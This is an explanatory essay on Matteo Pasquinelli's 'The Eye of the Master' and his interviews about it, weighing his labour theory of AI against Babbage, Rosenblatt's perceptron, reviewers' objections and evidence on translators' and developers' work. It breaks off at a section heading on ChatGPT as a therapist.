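# Matteo Pasquinelli's interviews and talks on "The Eye of the Master"

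## The book's argument and its launch in autumn 2023

Matteo Pasquinelli is a philosopher of science at Ca' Foscari University in Venice. *The Eye of the Master* (Pasquinelli, 2023) presents the history of artificial intelligence (AI) as a history of work, covering how people divided it, who supervised them, and how engineers then built machines on the same plan. Verso, a left-wing publisher, published it on 10 October 2023. The book won the Deutscher Memorial Prize, an award for books in the Marxist tradition, in 2024, and Pasquinelli lists translations into eight languages on his website. He has since defended the argument at launches, in magazine and radio interviews, on a podcast and in a prize lecture, mostly before audiences on the left and in the art world.

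One of the book's two main theses is that AI automates the social division of labour, the splitting of work into separate tasks across a whole society. Pasquinelli contrasts this with the common view that AI researchers are copying the brain. He writes that the inner code of AI comes from "the intelligence of labour and social relations".

The other thesis is that human cooperation comes first and machines follow. Workers divide a job, coordinate their tools and settle into a routine, and only when the arrangement works does somebody build a machine modelled on it. In the concluding chapter, which the art journal e-flux republished in December 2023, Pasquinelli writes that labour has to become "mechanical" on its own before machinery can replace it, an idea he traces back to Adam Smith. He calls the whole position the labour theory of automation. Applied to AI, it becomes the labour theory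 of AI, which holds that all labour passes knowledge into machines and that the way people divide work shapes how engineers design AI.

### De Prony's tables and Babbage's engine

The book's clearest case concerns printed tables of logarithms. Astronomers and navigators relied on these tables because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In 1791 the French revolutionary government, which was moving the country to decimal measures, needed new tables because it wanted to divide the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90. It gave the job to the mathematician Gaspard de Prony. He took his method from Adam Smith's account of pin-making, in which each worker performs one small step, and later recalled deciding to "manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins".

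According to *The Tables du Cadastre*, an account of the project, half a dozen mathematicians chose the formulas. A small second group distributed the calculations and collated the results. About 60 to 80 people, then called computers, did the arithmetic, which required only addition and subtraction. Most were hairdressers who had lost their work in the Revolution.

What let hairdressers compute logarithms was the method of differences. It is easiest to see with square numbers:

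| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

The first differences are the gaps between neighbouring squares, and the second differences are the gaps between those gaps. The second difference is always 2, so a clerk who has reached 16 can find the next square without multiplying. The clerk adds 2 to the previous first difference, 7, to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. The next round gives 11 and 36. (Pasquinelli mistakenly writes in his own summary that the difference between consecutive squares remains constant, which is true only of the second difference.) The differences for logarithms never become constant at any level, but over a short stretch of the table a formula of the same type comes close enough. A mathematician has to choose that formula, but the long columns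 of additions that follow don't require one.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician and inventor, saw that a machine could take over the work of the third group. His Difference Engine was to run on steam and calculate a whole table without stopping. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), he explained the principle with clocks, one for each column of numbers. Writing down only the figures shown by clock C would give the series of squares, though this simple mechanism, like Babbage's first model, could carry it only to "the three first figures".

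Pasquinelli draws two principles from the episode. The first is that a new machine imitates and replaces an earlier division of labour. The second, which economists call the Babbage principle, is that an employer who splits a job into small tasks can buy exactly the amount of skill each task needs. In Babbage's example of needle-making, a man who tempered needles earned eight or ten shillings a day, while turning a wheel was worth sixpence. With twelve pence to the shilling, a master who let the temperer turn the wheel would pay sixteen to twenty times the going rate for that part of the day. Dividing the work therefore gives the employer both a design for a machine and a price for each task's labour. Pasquinelli concludes that computation began as a way both to automate mental work and to calculate its cost.

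The case fits the second thesis well, since the human division of labour came before the engine. It is weaker as proof that labour *invented* the computer, because the method of differences was older than de Prony's workshop, and without it he could not have reduced the third group's work to addition. Mathematics shaped the division of labour at least as much as the division of labour shaped the machine. The historian Lorraine Daston, on whom Pasquinelli draws, also warns that the histories of divided labour and mechanical intelligence "neither began nor ended" with this story. Astronomical observatories and the makers of nautical almanacs had organised large amounts of calculation long before. Babbage never finished the Difference Engine, so the case shows where a design came from but not what happens to workers once such a machine runs.

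### From the factory master to the neural network

The book's title is an industrial-era phrase for the employer's supervision of work. In *Models of Hand and Head*, an interview for the Karlsruhe journal UMBAU, Pasquinelli and Caffoni trace that supervision through workshops, plantations and assembly lines to the data systems of today's gig economy. A master in a small workshop could see the whole process at once. By the end of the nineteenth century production had spread too far for that, and in Pasquinelli's account supervision came to rely on the telegraph, statistics and eventually computer networks. He sees AI as its latest form.

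This argument leads Pasquinelli to the unusual claim that machines have replaced managers before workers. In a 1947 lecture, the computing pioneer Alan Turing had expected the opposite order. He divided the people around an early computer into "masters", who plan its instructions, and "servants", who feed it cards, and thought machines would replace the servants first and, in time, perhaps the masters too. Pasquinelli responds that on delivery and ride-hailing platforms, software assigns and checks the work, while people still do the riding and driving. This is a persuasive description of those platforms, but his further statement that AI will *always* need workers to produce its data is a forecast that nineteenth-century history can't settle.

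The title also has a technical meaning. Pasquinelli says that modern neural networks came from attempts to automate seeing, not from the hand calculation that Babbage wanted to mechanise. His main example is the perceptron, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s to sort images into classes. The perceptron treats every pixel of an image as a coordinate, so that the image becomes one point in a space of many dimensions. Pasquinelli traces this technique to psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities, as in IQ tests, and infers that AI carries on an older practice of ranking people by skill. The shared technique is evidence of ancestry, but whether a given system ranks workers today depends on what its owners do with it, and that has to be shown case by case.

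### The launches

Verso marketed the book to readers who were already familiar with Marx. In a 2023 letter to Verso's book club, also titled *The Eye of the Master*, the editorial director Sebastian Budgen said that Pasquinelli drew on Italian *operaismo*, a Marxist current that studied technology from the workers' point of view. He presented the book as "welcome relief" from press coverage of the singularity.

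The first launch on record was at Cambridge. Cambridge Digital Humanities' *The Eye of the Master* (2023) advertised an evening talk in the English Faculty on 8 November, followed by drinks. Leonardo Impett, a Cambridge researcher who works on machine vision, chaired it. Pasquinelli's website gives the date as 8 October, which is almost certainly a mistake. That day was a Sunday, two days before the book came out, and AI Forensics' *The Eye of the Master* (2023), an entry in a research project's log of his talks, also gives 8 November.

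The organisers used a version of the publisher's description, which follows the book's argument from Babbage's engines to "recent algorithms for image recognition and surveillance". It did not mention chatbots, although ChatGPT was almost a year old. The organisers of a Lisbon event the following May replaced the quoted phrase with a reference to large language models such as ChatGPT.

Two days after Cambridge, Pasquinelli spoke at the Historical Materialism conference in London, a gathering of Marxist scholars, on a panel at Birkbeck that Juan Grigera chaired. KIM (2023), a research group at the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe, published the programme. Impett spoke on machine vision, Senthil Babu of the French Institute of Pondicherry on the measurement of labour, and Paolo Caffoni, who would soon interview Pasquinelli for UMBAU, on machine translation. According to AI Forensics'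 *The Labour Theory of Automation from Babbage to AI* (2023), Pasquinelli's paper traced automation to late nineteenth-century methods of measuring labour and social behaviour, above all psychometrics.

The panel's organisers contrasted his book with the work of Aaron Benanav, who had argued in 2020 that people overstate AI's effect on jobs. Benanav emphasises deindustrialisation and stagnation, arguing that good jobs are scarce where factories shed workers and the economy barely grows, whether or not machines improve. Pasquinelli focuses on platform companies and AI monopolies, and on their new ways of measuring and disciplining work.

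Like Benanav, Pasquinelli thinks the fear that AI will fully replace jobs is misguided; in his view, algorithms replace management and multiply insecure jobs. The two disagree about what makes work bad. Benanav's view implies that faster growth should improve workers' position even with the software in place, while Pasquinelli's implies that an algorithm could still set the pace and the pay even if employment held steady. Pasquinelli concedes, though, that the gig economy's revenues remain small beside those of traditional local sectors, which supports Benanav on the question of scale.

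The London programme was also the launch text that dealt directly with large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. KIM described recent machine learning as the "automation of automation". A loom repeats one fixed set of movements, so a different job needs a different machine. A single large model can translate, answer questions and describe images, because it learns the pattern of each task from data. This idea connects Babbage to ChatGPT in Pasquinelli's theory, but it is in some tension with the second thesis. People must still have done the work that the model learns from, but nobody needs to have divided it into simple steps first, as de Prony did.

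On 30 November Pasquinelli presented the book to the New Practice in Art and Technology programme at the Technical University of Berlin. Lars Pinkwart chaired, and the only surviving record is the entry on Pasquinelli's website. On 15 December he spoke at the Berlin bookshop Pro qm, in English, as AI Forensics' *Pro qm* (2023) confirms. Henning Schmidgen, a historian of science at the Bauhaus University in Weimar, chaired. Pasquinelli cites Schmidgen's research on the timing of nerve signals in the book. This launch was the most open to the public and had the most combative announcement. Pro qm's *The Eye of the Master* included a paragraph, missing from the Cambridge announcement, that dismisses autonomous AI as "pure fantasy" and calls for a new AI literacy among scientists, journalists and activists.

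### Known interviews and talks

- 8 November 2023, Cambridge: announcement only.
- 10 November 2023, Historical Materialism, London: programme and a short summary of his paper.
- 30 November 2023, Technical University of Berlin: list entry only.
- 12 December 2023, interview with Richard Hames for Verso's blog. Verso also has a podcast episode with the two men, and a video, Verso's *Matteo Pasquinelli on Artificial Intelligence, Automation, Work, and Algorithms*.
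- 15 December 2023, Pro qm, Berlin: recording.
- 18 December 2023, online series Mental Ecologies of Images: recording.
- 18 January 2024, UMBAU, with Paolo Caffoni: text.
- 30 January to 20 March 2024, talks in Venice, Siena and Florence: list entries only.
- 12 April 2024, interview with Giovanni Fava for the magazine Micromega, in Italian: list entry.
- 28 and 29 May 2024, Lisbon: announcements only, the second in AI Forensics' *Artificial Intelligence Design and the Logic of Social Cooperation* (2024).
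- 18 June 2024, interview with Toni Navarro, in Spanish: text, El Salto's *El problema de la IA no tiene que ver con la inteligencia* (2024).
- Summer 2024, interview in issue 44 of the magazine 032c: text, Anderson's *What is AI?* (2024). Pasquinelli's website dates it to winter 2023/24.
- 27 August 2025, Swiss radio, with Mattia Pello: recording, in Italian.
- 7 November 2025, Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture: abstract in AI Forensics' *Vectors for Workers* (2025), and a written paper with the same title, Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2026).
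- 16 February 2026, panel in Berlin: announcement only, AI Forensics' *Critique of AI* (2026).
- Undated, Model Collapse festival, Vienna: title only, in AI Forensics' *Labour*.

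## The Verso and UMBAU interviews: why he calls AI automated labour

On 12 December 2023 Verso posted a video in which Richard Hames, an audio producer at the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, interviewed Pasquinelli about the book. Verso (2024) reissued the conversation as a podcast the following November. The short written summary restates the thesis that AI imitates labour and social relations, and lists IQ tests and algorithms among the topics. It adds that Pasquinelli expects AI to leave people "working more, not less", but doesn't give his reasons.

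"Working more" could mean longer hours for the same people or more jobs overall. Pasquinelli touched on both two years later in *Vectors for Workers*, his Deutscher lecture. On hours, he cited Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of household technology, and the writer Astra Taylor, who found that automation at home left women with more work. On jobs, he summarised the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish three effects of new technology: machines take over some tasks, lower costs raise demand for goods and labour, and new tasks appear for people to do. Total employment depends on which effects are larger, so their model doesn't by itself predict more work. Housework is a closer precedent for longer hours, but the comparison is imperfect because firms, unlike households, can lay people off.

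Paolo Caffoni's interview for UMBAU, which appeared on 18 January 2024, sets out more of the reasoning.

### The truck driver and "all labour is logic"

The book opens with a truck driver, whom Pasquinelli describes as a cognitive worker. He told Caffoni that the driver was his father. When Caffoni asked whether hand movements should count as intellectual activity, Pasquinelli replied that manual labour is intellectual and that "you don't need a philosopher to see that".

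Pasquinelli argues that abstract thought grows out of practical activity. People first calculated with their hands, and later carried out the same movements in their heads. He relies on Peter Damerow, a historian of science who held that people learn by turning actions on real objects into "mental models". Damerow and his colleague Wolfgang Lefèvre also stressed that anyone who uses a tool learns more from it than its designer put into it. If they are right, ordinary work keeps producing new knowledge, which engineers can later build into machines.

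Pasquinelli condenses this into the phrase "all labour is logic". He told Anderson that even unconscious activities follow a logic, and gave the example of taxi drivers, whose smartphones left traces in data centres. Companies saw that they could use those traces to organise the drivers' work. Isabella Consolati of the Polytechnic University of Turin explains the driving example in *A proposito di Matteo Pasquinelli, Nell'occhio dell'algoritmo* (2026), a review of the Italian edition. On this view, engineers can automate driving because drivers follow a logic made up of social conventions, habits and practical experience, which a self-driving system imitates.

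But "logic" can mean two things. De Prony's clerks followed written rules, while drivers mostly don't. In *The Labor Theory of AI* (2025), his review for the New York Review of Books, the writer Ben Tarnoff points out that he could give a reader exact directions from his house to theirs but couldn't explain how to drive as exactly. Neural networks don't need such an explanation because they extract statistical patterns from many examples.

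The slogan is false of driving if "logic" means a written procedure. It is true of driving if "logic" means any regularity that a machine can learn from examples, but the weather has logic in that sense too, and nobody's labour produces the weather. The slogan helps explain why engineers can automate a skill, but it doesn't yet show that the organisation of work shaped the machine that performs it.

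### The poet's metaphor and "statistical culture"

Caffoni also asked what the "eye of the master" can't see. Pasquinelli answered, "The metaphor of a poet," then extended this to any act of invention or creation, including the affects and conflicts of everyday life. He said AI instead offers a normalised synthesis of cultural heritage, and gave pictures from the image generators DALL-E and Midjourney as examples. A model learns which features usually go together in its training pictures, so a plain request for a castle tends to produce the features most pictured castles share.

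"With AI, mass culture has become statistical culture," he said, adding that this idea still needed work. One consequence he named is that people have started to look at culture statistically themselves. Scholars who practise "distant reading", for instance, run statistics over large collections of texts.

This is a reasonable account of what image generators produce by default, but a much weaker argument that AI can't invent. Pasquinelli told Anderson that the technique can "generate unseen artifacts at will", so novelty alone can't separate the poet from the model. He would still have to explain what else a metaphor needs, perhaps some experience behind it, but he doesn't do so in the UMBAU interview.

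Caffoni then said that language models such as GPT and Google's BERT had called into question what people mean by an author, an artist or language itself. He asked whether this was a technical shift or reflected a changing division of labour. Pasquinelli asked in return whether people hadn't already begun to doubt these ideas before the large models took over.

Pasquinelli gave no examples, but the critic Roland Barthes proclaimed the death of the author in 1967, and two years later the philosopher Michel Foucault gave a lecture asking what an author is. Both came decades before GPT, so the chronology supports Pasquinelli. But his theory holds that changes in work shaped the technology, and a dispute among French theorists is not evidence of how engineers came to build GPT.

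### IQ tests and the perceptron

Pasquinelli connects labour to neural networks mainly through the IQ test. Under the Babbage principle, an employer gains by grading workers according to skill. Psychologists later developed statistical measures of mental skill. Pasquinelli told Caffoni that Rosenblatt then constructed the perceptron "by automating the principles of psychometrics".

A small perceptron is simple enough to work through by hand. Each input *x* is a number, such as 1 for a lit pixel and 0 for a dark one. The machine multiplies every input by a weight *w*, adds up the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold *θ*:

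*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ*

The machine outputs yes if the score exceeds the threshold, and no otherwise. For example, suppose an image has two pixels on the left and two on the right, and the machine should output yes when only the left pair is lit and no when only the right pair is. Every weight starts at 1, and the threshold is also 1. The left pair scores 1 + 1 = 2, which is above the threshold, so the machine correctly outputs yes. The right pair also scores 2, so the machine wrongly outputs yes again.

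In a simple version of the learning rule, the machine corrects this error by subtracting 1 from the weight of each lit pixel. The two right-hand weights fall to 0, so the right pair now scores 0 while the left pair still scores 2. Both answers are now correct, although nobody gave the machine a rule about left and right. Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron sorted images with a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

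The perceptron does resemble mental testing. A psychologist can treat a person's results on ten tests as ten coordinates, weight them and add them into one score. A cut-off then divides people into two classes, as the perceptron divides images.

Rosenblatt had worked in psychometrics himself, so the connection is more than a resemblance. According to a biographical page, *Frank Rosenblatt*, he took a doctorate in psychology at Cornell in 1956 with a dissertation on a new technique of multivariate analysis, the study of many measurements at once. He applied it to psychometric data from more than 200 undergraduates. This required 2.5 million arithmetic operations, and he designed and built his own computer to help with them. He had therefore automated psychometrics several years before the perceptron. This supports Pasquinelli's claim better than anything Pasquinelli mentioned to Caffoni.

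But Rosenblatt said he was studying the brain. He wrote in his laboratory's bulletin that the machine came from a search for "the physical mechanisms which underlie human experience and intelligence" (Rosenblatt, 1958). In *The Perceptron* (1958), his paper in *Psychological Review*, he presented it as a "hypothetical nervous system" and a bridge between biophysics and psychology. The University of Houston's *Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron* explains that he also modelled the learning rule on biology, starting from the observation that connections between neurons strengthen and weaken with experience.

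Rosenblatt may not have recognised everything he had borrowed, and he had a machine to promote, but his statements are still hard to reconcile with an account that leaves out the brain. Most likely, he took much of the mathematics from psychometrics, and the network and its changing connections from ideas about neurons. Mosteirin and Dobson (2025) also trace the machine to "an interdisciplinary mix of ideas" in *Perceptron*, their book on Rosenblatt.

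Pasquinelli has moved towards this view. In *Vectors for Workers* he wrote that Rosenblatt developed the perceptron "not simply" by imitating biological networks, but with techniques from psychometrics. The newer wording fits the evidence better, but it weakens the contrast Verso used to sell the book, between imitating the brain and imitating labour, since Rosenblatt could do both.

In *Entre Acertos, Erros e Questões, o Pós-Operaísmo Debate os Algoritmos*, the Brazilian reviewer Felipe Fortes (2025) makes the related objection that neuroscience and AI have influenced each other. His example, software that helps doctors detect neurological disease, shows AI helping brain science. Rosenblatt would have been the better example, since in his case brain science influenced AI.

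Pasquinelli also drew a political conclusion, telling Caffoni that the power to decide what counts as a normal mind has passed from public institutions such as asylums, hospitals and schools to corporate monopolies with their platforms and data centres. As with the ranking of workers, the evidence for this would have to come from what companies do now.

### From images to language

Near the end of the interview, Pasquinelli acknowledged that the book's survey stops in the 1960s, and for that reason he called it "a pre-history" of AI. He thought the early period was necessary for understanding which "cognitive fossils" today's systems have inherited from connectionism, the approach to AI based on neural networks. The book mainly follows visual AI, he said, but large language models "directly evolved" from it.

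The common ancestry is real, since a language model also consists largely of weighted sums arranged in many layers, but "directly" is too strong. Pasquinelli told Anderson that the deep learning revolution began in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students succeeded at complex image recognition, and that researchers then applied the approach to text. The success in image recognition did persuade many researchers to take neural networks seriously.

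The design behind ChatGPT, however, came out of machine translation. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper mostly by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the "T" in GPT, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. For each word, a transformer calculates how much to draw on every other word in the passage. This technique is called attention, and translation researchers had developed an earlier form of it because a system producing a German sentence needs to refer back to different parts of the English one.

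The transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, which other researchers had introduced for image recognition in 2015. By 2020, researchers were in turn using transformers to classify images. Visual and language AI have common origins and have borrowed techniques from each other, but neither simply developed out of the other.

Translation would have supported Pasquinelli's theory better than vision. It is a paid trade, and machine translation systems learned partly from documents that professional translators had produced, including the proceedings of the European Parliament, so anyone can trace how workers' knowledge passed into the machine.

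His next project, AIMODELS, moves in this direction. It is a five-year project funded by the European Research Council, and it began in Venice in January 2024. Pasquinelli told Caffoni that it would study how scholars and engineers formalised language, and how this prepared the way for information technology and AI. It would also examine how language became central to work under post-Fordism, the service and information economy that followed mass factory production. He summed up the programme as the history of AI as "the automation of linguistics".

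By the time of *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli was tracing ChatGPT to the mathematician Claude Shannon's statistical model of printed English, a much more direct predecessor of a system that predicts text. In 1951, Shannon estimated how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage.

### Does the history of work explain neural networks?

Several reviewers doubted that a history of industrial labour could explain the design of neural networks. In *Unlearning Machines* (New Left Review, February 2024), Rob Lucas admired the book but found its attempt to tie the perceptron to the division of labour "less well-developed" than the rest. Pasquinelli presents the perceptron as automating the "labour of perception", but Marc Kohlbry argued in his 2024 review in Critical Inquiry that this doesn't explain concretely how relations between workers and employers drive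 technology.

Tarnoff makes the most detailed objection. He accepts that Babbage borrowed from factory management, but points out that Babbage's engines never worked as planned and that the computers of the 1940s came from military needs, such as breaking codes, aiming artillery and doing the mathematics for the hydrogen bomb. Tarnoff also objects that Pasquinelli jumps from industrial Britain to American AI researchers of the mid-twentieth century without examining how computers changed work in between or afterwards. He argues that without that evidence, nobody can tell how much Babbage matters to what came later.

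The military point damages his argument less than it seems to, at least for the first electronic computers. Before the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the earliest, teams of human computers, many of them women, calculated artillery tables by hand. Their work resembled that of de Prony's workshop, except that the army was in charge instead of a factory owner.

The military's role counts for more against his account of neural networks, because the US Navy funded Rosenblatt in the hope that his machine would learn to spot enemy vessels. Pasquinelli could answer that keeping watch is also labour, but if every human ability counts as labour, almost nothing could disprove the theory. In *Vectors for Workers* he deals with the military in a footnote, granting it a role and mentioning scholars who think that war only speeds up existing technologies.

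Tarnoff's complaint about missing evidence still stands, and other reviewers share it. In the journal Tecnoscienza in 2025, Lara Marziali wondered whether the theory would hold up against everyday histories of how people use machines. Consolati draws another difficulty from Marx, who thought that applied science set large-scale industry apart from the earlier workshops and criticised Babbage for stopping at the workshop stage. If Marx was right, the pattern in de Prony's project may not apply to a research laboratory in the 1950s.

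Pasquinelli published his reply, *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, in June 2024, after Kohlbry's review and nine months before Tarnoff's. Much of it answers a different charge, Kohlbry's claim that the book's method was not designed to elevate the voices of people whom these technologies had impoverished. Pasquinelli called this a "political reversal" of his purpose. He said he had written a history of the links between labour and technology, not an ethnography, and wanted to credit the lower classes with knowledge that historians of science often overlook. He mentioned that he comes from a working-class background.

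He then criticised value-form theory, a school of Marxism with which he associates Kohlbry. It starts from money and commodities, while Pasquinelli starts from production. He argued that its followers notice that two things have a similar structure and conclude that one produced the other. The philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, for example, linked the abstract ideas of Greek philosophy to the first coins. Pasquinelli accepts this kind of reasoning for beginning a hypothesis, but not usually for establishing a thesis.

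Pasquinelli acknowledged that labour theories can make the same mistake. In the 1930s Franz Borkenau claimed that the division of labour had directly produced the mechanical thinking of the scientific revolution. Henryk Grossmann objected that Borkenau had skipped the steps in between, above all the part played by actual technology. Pasquinelli sides with Grossmann, but Kohlbry's complaint about the perceptron is much the same as Grossmann's about Borkenau, and his reply doesn't answer it. In *Vectors for Workers* Pasquinelli went on to assert a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of structure, between labour, automation and the commodity. By his own standard, this claim is only a starting point, and he still needs to explain the steps that connect them.

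A more promising case in the lecture is ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which Hinton's students had their success in 2012. Its makers relied heavily on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people to do small online tasks. They split the work of recognising objects into thousands of tiny jobs, and neural networks then learned from the workers' answers. The division of labour demonstrably entered these networks through their training data, but their basic design was older than the website.

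## The 032c interview: ChatGPT, translators and therapy

Anderson's interview in 032c, a Berlin fashion and art magazine, contains Pasquinelli's fullest surviving answers on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in its training data). The UMBAU conversation dealt mostly with history, but Anderson asked about things people were already doing with ChatGPT, such as talking through their problems. Several of the answers are therefore predictions or factual claims that readers can check against later evidence.

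### Images as points in space

Pasquinelli defined AI as a technique for extracting patterns from data using "multi-dimensional analysis". In his example, an image of 20 by 20 pixels is a single point in a space of 400 dimensions, one for each pixel's brightness. He said that similar images lie in the same part of that space.

Nobody can picture 400 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Take images of only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An image with a bright left pixel and a dark right one might be (0.9, 0.1), which is a point on an ordinary graph. A slightly duller version is (0.8, 0.2), and an image with the bright pixel on the right is (0.1, 0.9). By Pythagoras's theorem, the first image is 0.14 away from the second and 1.13 away from the third. For images *a* and *b* with *n* pixels, the same rule gives the distance

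*d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)*

With four pixels in a two-by-two square, an image can contain a vertical line. The coordinates below run from top left to bottom right.

| Image | Coordinates | Distance from the first image |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line on the left | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| The same line, slightly faded | (0.9, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.22 |
| Completely black | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.41 |
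| Bright line on the right | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |

The last two rows show a problem with Pasquinelli's explanation. Most people would say the two lines resemble each other more than either resembles a black square, yet the black square is closer. Raw brightness values are poor coordinates for recognising shapes. A modern neural network calculates new coordinates in each layer, and most of the work is training it until these coordinates place pictures with the same label close together.

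Pasquinelli told Anderson that researchers first tried to recognise images in two dimensions and failed, and that the breakthrough came when they switched to many dimensions. But Rosenblatt's perceptron already had 400 inputs in the late 1950s, so the extra dimensions can't explain why success took until 2012. The network that Hinton's students built that year also relied on the two-dimensional layout of a picture. It slid small filters across neighbouring pixels, so it could find a line anywhere in the picture. The main changes since Rosenblatt were more layers, far more labelled pictures and much faster chips.

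Pasquinelli said that words also form clusters in such a space. A word has no pixels to supply its coordinates, but one simple method is to count the words that appear near it. Suppose that in a set of texts "tea" occurs eight times near "drink" and once near "station", which puts it at the point (8, 1). If the same counts put "coffee" at (7, 2) and "train" at (1, 9), then "tea" is 1.4 away from "coffee" and 10.6 away from "train". A large language model learns its coordinates instead of counting them, and uses thousands for each word, but words that people use in similar ways still end up near one another.

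He added that a computer is "blind", since it processes numbers the same way whether they stand for a picture or something else. That is why one technique can handle images, words and sound. But a photograph and a sentence describing it don't automatically get similar numbers. In 2021 OpenAI trained a system called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, moving each picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. People had written those captions, so CLIP is a better example of human work becoming part of a machine than anything Pasquinelli said about geometry.

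The last step in Pasquinelli's account is generation. He said a model can produce new paintings from a museum's collection. Producing an image that nobody has seen is trivial, since 400 pixels that are either black or white allow 2⁴⁰⁰ different images, a number with 121 digits. Nearly all of them look like static, so the hard part is finding the tiny regions in this range of possible images that hold recognisable pictures. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, for example, started from static and changed it in small steps, each bringing it closer to those regions. ChatGPT instead adds one word or piece of a word at a time, after calculating how likely each possible continuation is. Pasquinelli's metaphor of "navigating" human culture fits DALL-E well and ChatGPT more loosely.

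### Can machines learn?

When Anderson asked whether machines can learn, Pasquinelli contested the idea. He argued that AI is "only a technique of modelling" and that industrial automation has always used human terms for its machines. The word "computer", for example, was once a job title.

He is right that adjusting weights is very unlike a child's learning. But the engineer Arthur Samuel, who popularised the term "machine learning" in a 1959 paper on a draughts-playing program, meant something modest by it, that his program got better with practice. People call that learning when a person or an animal does it, so in that sense machines do learn.

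Pasquinelli went further and said that AI "has nothing to do with human intelligence". This is hard to reconcile with his own theory, in which workers' knowledge passes into machines, and with his remark later in the interview that ChatGPT automates "collected intelligence". Perhaps he meant that AI's material comes from human intelligence but its procedure doesn't resemble it, which would be defensible.

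He also called the wish to copy children's learning in machines "a very colonial project", citing *Surrogate Humanity*, by Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, on how automation has made the work of women, servants and enslaved people invisible. That history is relevant to who does the hidden work behind AI, but it gives no obvious reason to object to studying how children learn.

### Translators and their pay

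Anderson mentioned writer friends who feared that machines would replace human creativity. Pasquinelli replied with the example of translators. He said ChatGPT would replace them "in a way", but by automating "microtasks" and leaving the whole skill with people. He expected translators to take ChatGPT or DeepL, a translation program, for granted very soon. He thought that because the tools make people more productive, they would also put everyone in office and creative work under pressure to perform.

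He was right about everyday use. The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"), reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing. Peng said that 99.1% of professional translators in China now work with machines, and that companies deliver about 40% of assignments through post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, likewise found that most translators saw their work shifting from translation to post-editing.

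Pasquinelli did not discuss pay, where many translators have felt the change most. A Czech subtitle translator interviewed for the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* said that a big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. At the lower rate, a translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly income. Yet a translator in Taiwan told the newspaper that careful checking is two or three times harder than translating, because he has to examine both texts at once. CIOL, the British institute for linguists, quotes a translator whose main agency halved its post-editing rates and asked for a further cut a year later.

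The Babbage principle, which Pasquinelli's book stresses, gives a reason to expect this. Agencies have divided translation into drafting, which software does very cheaply, and correcting, which they pay for as less skilled work. The translators deny that correcting takes less skill. But the Financial Times reports that many experienced translators now refuse the work and that less skilled people are replacing them.

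"Microtasks" is also a misleading word for the work that software now does. It suggests minor chores, but translators now check drafts made by software, and drafting is the part of the job that involves deciding how to express a meaning in another language.

Automating part of a job can also eliminate whole jobs. If correcting a draft takes 60% of the time that translating from scratch did, six people can do the work of ten, and the other four keep their jobs only if demand grows by two thirds. In the United States, demand doesn't seem to have grown enough. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of employment has fallen almost 20% from its peak, and their typical wages are consistently below the national average for the first time.

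The decline began before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that greater use of Google Translate was associated with lower employment of translators. In a summary for Convoco, they estimated that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than they would otherwise have expected. These were mostly jobs that employers never created, so looking only for translators replaced by machines can miss the harm.

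The evidence from other countries is more mixed. Peng said the number of people working in translation in China was still growing by 0.9% a year, but he heads a translation school and has an interest in sounding optimistic. Canada's federal Translation Bureau plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030. Of the 197 translators in Quebec who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and 52.8% were not. Fewer than a fifth of the association's members started the survey, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to do so.

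Pasquinelli's prediction fits most translators who still have work, because their jobs have changed more than they have disappeared. But he was wrong to say that ChatGPT "won't replace the work of a single individual". According to Peng, companies deliver nearly 30% of Chinese assignments by machine alone, and the Financial Times has heard that more companies are dropping the human check.

### What employers now expect

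The forecast of rising pressure has proved more accurate. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that employees of the interpreting company LanguageLine Solutions complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

The most detailed evidence comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer sent an email in June 2025 asking for double the output within twelve months. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The request is a clear example of the expectation that Pasquinelli described.

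The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the order itself had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. In the researchers' more cautious estimate, AI raised output per developer by 46%, after removing changes common to the whole company in a given month. The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools, so others may gain less.

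The load on each code reviewer doubled, because the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These changes modestly support Pasquinelli's expectation, in the Verso interview, that AI will leave people "working more, not less". But the extra days explain at most a fifth of the added output, and He and colleagues didn't measure stress or pay.

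### ChatGPT as a therapist

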